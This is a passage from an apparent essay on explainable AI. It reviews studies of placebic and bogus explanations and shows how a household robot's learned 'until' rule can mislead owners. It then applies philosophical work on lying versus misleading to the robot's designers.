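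Other people pay little attention to explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with the help of an AI's prediction. Some also received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not faithfully describe how the AI worked. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those with bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those with none. An owner who ignores the robot's sentence altogether learns nothing from it but isn't misled by it.

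### Explanations that convey nothing

A justification can also influence people without conveying a rule. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copy machine for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no information.

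In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty reasons of this kind, which they call "placebic" explanations, in a mock-up of a nutrition app. For example, the app told users that it needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Thirty people with IT backgrounds used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

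| Explanation | Felt they understood how the app processed the data | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Trust ratings were also similar for the placebic and real explanations, and mostly higher than with no explanation. The groups were too small for statistical tests, so Eiband and colleagues only describe the results and call for larger studies.

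Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases with real explanations, placebic ones or none, then did ten more without help. Participants found the real and placebic explanations equally satisfying. In the test, however, those who had received real explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received placebic ones, and earned larger bonuses than either other group. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people who had received no explanations, and placebic explanations didn't improve performance.

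Designers can produce this effect by accident. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe a study in which people watched videos of robots crossing a field of lava and rolling boulders. One robot "thought aloud" by displaying its estimates of how good each possible action was, but the numbers had no labels and participants weren't told what they meant. People with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with an AI background found this robot the hardest to understand but still considered it more intelligent. Ehsan and Riedl had not expected this, and call such unintended harms "explainability pitfalls".

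More recent experiments also suggest that trust or confidence can rise without better understanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people trusted a system more when it gave explanations, whether as pictures, rules or ordinary language, but did not rate it as more understandable or predictable. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of energy forecasts on two language models that stood in for human readers. Across 2,730 judgments, the explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks, and empty text also raised confidence. The models also seemed to become worse at detecting unreliable forecasts.

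*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that full explanations of an agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Explanations that compared the agent's choice with an alternative did better.

None of these studies used temporal-logic rules, but they matter here because people in the shopping-robot study only rated how much they understood and trusted the robot, and were never tested on their understanding. A better experiment would include a placebic control. One group of owners could hear "I must stay docked until my battery is full", and the control group "I stayed docked because of my rule about docking". If both groups predicted equally well what the robot would do about a dead charger, the first group would have learned nothing useful about that case from their explanation, however much they liked it.

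An owner may also turn a real explanation into something like a placebic one by reading into it the rule they would have wanted. The owner in the second row of the earlier table already thought that a robot on a dead charger would wait, and they take the robot's "until" as confirmation. Their predictions don't change, but they now believe the robot told them what they had only guessed. If that makes them more confident, the justification is misleading rather than merely useless. It also doesn't help by giving them a rough model in place of none, because they had the same model before the robot said anything.

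### When the demonstrations don't settle the rule

The argument also depends on the robot's rule being the right one to compare with the owner's reading. It is the right one for predicting what the robot will do. But if the robot learned its rule from demonstrations, the owner's reading may fit those demonstrations just as well.

If the battery became full in every demonstration, including those that showed behaviour to avoid, then d U f and d W f have the same truth value on all of them. The two formulas differ only on traces where the robot is always docked and its battery is never full.

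More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. If people with either rule in mind would behave the same way whenever the battery fills, each demonstration is equally likely under both rules. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of such demonstrations changes the odds between the two rules.

The program still has to choose one formula, and it normally chooses the smaller. The formula d U f has three symbols. If the program has no symbol for weak until, it must write the alternative as (d U f) or G d, which has six symbols, not counting brackets. It will then choose d U f only because it is shorter. If the program has the symbol W, the two formulas are the same size, and the choice may depend on which it tries first. The requirement that the battery become full, which prompts the robot to send for a battery pack at two in the morning, may therefore come from the program's list of operators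 and not from anything the demonstrators did.

A precise rendering can mislead readers about the evidence behind a rule. "My battery must be full at some point" accurately states the rule the robot follows. But an owner may reasonably take it to mean that the people who trained the robot required this, when the demonstrations show only that the battery did become full. A vaguer sentence might represent the evidence better but describe the robot's behaviour less well.

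The robot could avoid the dilemma by making two separate statements: "My rule is that my battery must be full at some point. In every example I learned from, it filled, so nobody has shown me what to do if it can't." The owner can then predict what the robot will do and knows which part of the rule is a guess.

Engineers who extract rules from hardware and software often have an initial specification, and Germiniani and colleagues note that they can compare the rules with it. A household robot has no such document, but it can ask its owner. It would need to ask whether its sentence allows it to wait forever on a dead charger, and whether the owner would want it to. Suppose the rule actually forbids this. If the owner says yes to the first question and no to the second, they have misread a rule they agree with, and the robot should explain it better. If they say yes to both, the robot may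 have learned the wrong rule.

That second case complicates Langley's definition of justified agency, under which an agent follows society's norms and explains its actions in terms of those norms. If the household's norm uses the weak until but the robot follows the strong one, the robot truthfully cites a rule that differs slightly from the norm. An owner who reads the justification as a weak until then understands the norm but mispredicts the robot. The justification still misleads the owner, but the best remedy is to change the robot's rule rather than the sentence.

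### Who is responsible for a predictable misreading

The docking robot's sentence is true, at least as a logician would understand it. Philosophers have long debated whether misleading someone with a true statement is any better than lying to them.

The weak and exclusive readings involve different kinds of false belief. Every trace that satisfies d U f also satisfies d W f, so the robot does keep the rule that an owner with the weak reading expects. That owner is wrong only in thinking that the rule requires nothing more. Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, one of four principles he proposed for conversation, helps to explain the mistake. As Hong and Roth summarise it, speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. A listener may therefore assume that the robot would have mentioned it if the battery had to become full. An owner with the exclusive reading believes the robot follows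 a rule that it doesn't have and may break on any night.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul examines the common view that misleading people is morally better than lying to them. Her best-known example is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is no improper relationship". Because it was in the present tense, the statement was true if the relationship was over. Saul argues that misleading isn't better in general. According to Webber (2023), her reason is that the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or even differ much in means.

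One defence of the common view, which Jonathan Adler draws from Kant, is that people are responsible for their own inferences, so a speaker's duty ends with what they say. On this view, an owner who concludes that the robot may wait forever has only themselves to blame. Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who kept to safe streets and one who walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The second victim's carelessness helped cause the crime but doesn't make the mugger any less guilty. *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, a review of Saul's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that a person can be mugged without doing anything, whereas a person who is misled has to form the false belief.

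Even if that objection succeeds, it matters whether the listener's inference was reasonable. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, argues that speakers are responsible for whatever a listener is warranted in assuming. In one story, Sherlock Holmes asks Inspector Lestrade if he is armed. Lestrade replies that as long as he has his trousers he has a hip pocket, and as long as he has his hip pocket he has something in it. His reply would be true even if the pocket held only a beetle, but Holmes could then rightly complain that Lestrade had deceived him. By this standard, the owner's weak reading is warranted, because people use "until" that way in ordinary rules. An owner would not be warranted in thinking that the rule lapsed after 5,000 moments.

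A robot's designer usually doesn't intend to mislead anyone. In the slides for a talk to statisticians, Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, defines terms for careless speakers as well as dishonest ones. The examples in the last column apply her terms to the designer of a docking robot:

| Term | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Knowingly says something false in order to deceive | The robot says it always leaves once charged, and the designer knows it doesn't |
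| Deliberate misleading | Says something true in order to create a false belief | The designer keeps "until" because owners who misread it trust the robot more |
| Negligent falsehood | Says something false without checking it properly | The robot says "whenever" about a rule that applies only at the start, and nobody has checked the formula |
| Negligent misleading | Says something without enough care to avoid misleading people, when it is likely to mislead them | The robot says "until", and nobody has checked how owners understand it |

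Saul's example of negligent misleading is a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 cases are falling, without considering that people who don't know about a shortage of tests will draw the wrong conclusion. She also suggests that a false claim that is negligent from a health official may not be negligent from a bartender chatting to a friend. A company that sells robots is more like the official than the bartender.

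The table has no row for a designer who knows that many people misread "until" and uses the word anyway, without intending to deceive anyone. That designer seems at least as responsible as one who never checked how people read it. Ehsan and Riedl similarly warn against treating a lack of intent as an excuse. They distinguish pitfalls from "dark patterns", which are designs meant to trick users, but point out that someone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by using it deliberately. A company would be doing this if it learned of a misreading and kept the wording because it made owners trust the robot more.

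This conclusion holds even if Saul is wrong that misleading is as bad as lying. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* discusses her argument alongside that of Seana Shiffrin, who argues that lying is wrong in a distinctive way. If Shiffrin is right, misleading owners may be less bad than lying to them, but a designer who misleads them may still have wronged them.

The designer has two plausible defences. First, owners may stop listening to a longer sentence. That could justify the short version for routine answers, but not for an answer about a dead charger. Second, the robot learned its rule after it was sold, so the designer never saw the formula. But the designer chose the program that turns formulas into English and knew that it would write "until" for every U. The designer could therefore predict how owners would misread that word without knowing which rules the robot would learn.
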